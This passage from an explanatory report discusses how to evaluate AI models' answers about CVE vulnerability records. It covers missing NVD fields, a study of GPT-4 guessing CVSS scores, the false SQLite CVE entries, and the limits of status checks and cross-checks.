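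Newer records have gaps because, according to Berger, a surge of reports led NIST to all but stop its detailed analysis in February 2024. The NVD banner mentioned earlier marks records that NIST is not prioritizing. Product data is especially likely to be missing, because NIST has traditionally supplied the CPE names. If the numbering authority has also left out the product, the description may be the only place to find it. A contributor to Hipp's forum thread complains that MITRE often fills the required product field with "n/a", so a missing product name is not in itself a sign that a record is fake.

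A model may invent a value for a blank field because the question assumes that there is one and the rest of the record offers enough clues to make one up. Given the description "a remote attacker can execute arbitrary code", a model can easily produce a score of 9.8. To measure how good such guesses are, Turtiainen and colleagues gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 the descriptions alone and asked for the other fields, with exact numbers and no other text. Where NVD had a value, the model matched the version 3 score in 39% of cases, the full vector in 20% and the weakness code in 56%. The prompt didn't let the model abstain, so these figures don't show how often a chatbot would fill in a blank without being asked to. They suggest that if the 2023 model had filled in missing scores this way, about six in ten would have differed from the score NIST would have given.

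An invented value for a blank field is "unsupported" even if NIST later publishes the same number, because the model had no basis for it when it answered. Graders should also check whether a model has turned a blank field into a negative claim. For example, OpenCVE's page on CVE-2026-51302 shows "No remediation available yet" below the rejection notice. The phrase looks like an automatic entry for an empty field, but a model could easily summarize it as "SQLite has not fixed this flaw".

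### Safeguards and their limits

The sampling procedure already includes a dated snapshot of the source, which shows what text the model had and lets a grader separate the model's misreadings from errors in the source. The snapshot is not evidence that the text is true, since one taken of NVD on 30 July would include the false SQLite entries.

Once someone has corrected a record, displaying its status helps, provided that the status comes first. The security company Wiz publishes AI-generated pages about individual vulnerabilities, including pages on the withdrawn SQLite entries. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51291* states the flaw as fact and gives a patch date before mentioning that MITRE has rejected the record. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294* identifies the record as rejected in the first sentence and warns readers not to treat the technical claims as accurate. A hurried reader of the first page might stop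 at the patch date and miss the rejection. The status check in the answering procedure above avoids this problem because code reports the rejection before the model writes anything.

For the first four days, however, the false records were marked only as "published", so catching them would have required a check outside the database. The best place to check was the maintainer's own list, which for the SQLite entries was one web page. Many projects have no such page, and those that exist may omit a real flaw because the maintainers are slow or dispute the report. An unlisted flaw is best described as unconfirmed. Rejection isn't perfect evidence that a flaw is false either, since Coopersmith writes that MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch, which may have included the one advisory with a real bug.

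A cross-check also depends on the second source being independent. NVD, CISA, Red Hat and the Dutch center all carried the same claim, so a program that counted matching sources would have found four, even though the claim came only from the GitHub account. Red Hat later did its own analysis, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* now states that the reported flaw does not affect its products. But the false description still appears above that statement, so a search that splits pages into passages could retrieve the description without the statement.

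A program can check for some warning signs, such as a record whose only reference is an unknown GitHub account, or one with no link to a code change. Berger recommends both checks, and also looking for contradictory version data and for functions that the named version lacks. The simpler checks will also flag many genuine but poorly written records, so they are better for selecting entries for human review than for rejecting entries automatically.

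A system could also mark every record less than a week old as provisional. That would have covered the SQLite entries for as long as NVD displayed them as genuine. But at the 2026 publication rate, about 2,000 records would have the mark at any time, nearly all of them presumably real, and users would soon learn to ignore it. Hiding new records would be worse, because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure.

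Since no safeguard catches everything, an evaluator should report whether answers agree with the entries separately from whether the entries are true. Checking truth takes far more work than checking agreement, so it is realistic only for a random sample of entries, plus any with warning signs, which should be counted separately. If 3 of 60 randomly sampled entries are false, the estimated share of false entries is 5%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 14%. The evaluator can then report, for example, that 95% of answers agreed with NVD's entries on a given date and that about 5% of the entries were false.

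Comparisons with and without retrieval often use the same record as both the supplied text and the answer key, which can exaggerate the benefit of retrieval when the record is false. If 5% of the entries are false, a model that copies them all will score 100% for agreement with the record but only 95% for truth. The size of the exaggeration depends on how the model answers questions about those false entries without retrieval. If its answers are also false but differ from the record, the measured gain is 5 points too high. If its answers are true, the gain is 10 points too high, because the grader marks true answers without retrieval as errors and false answers with retrieval as correct.
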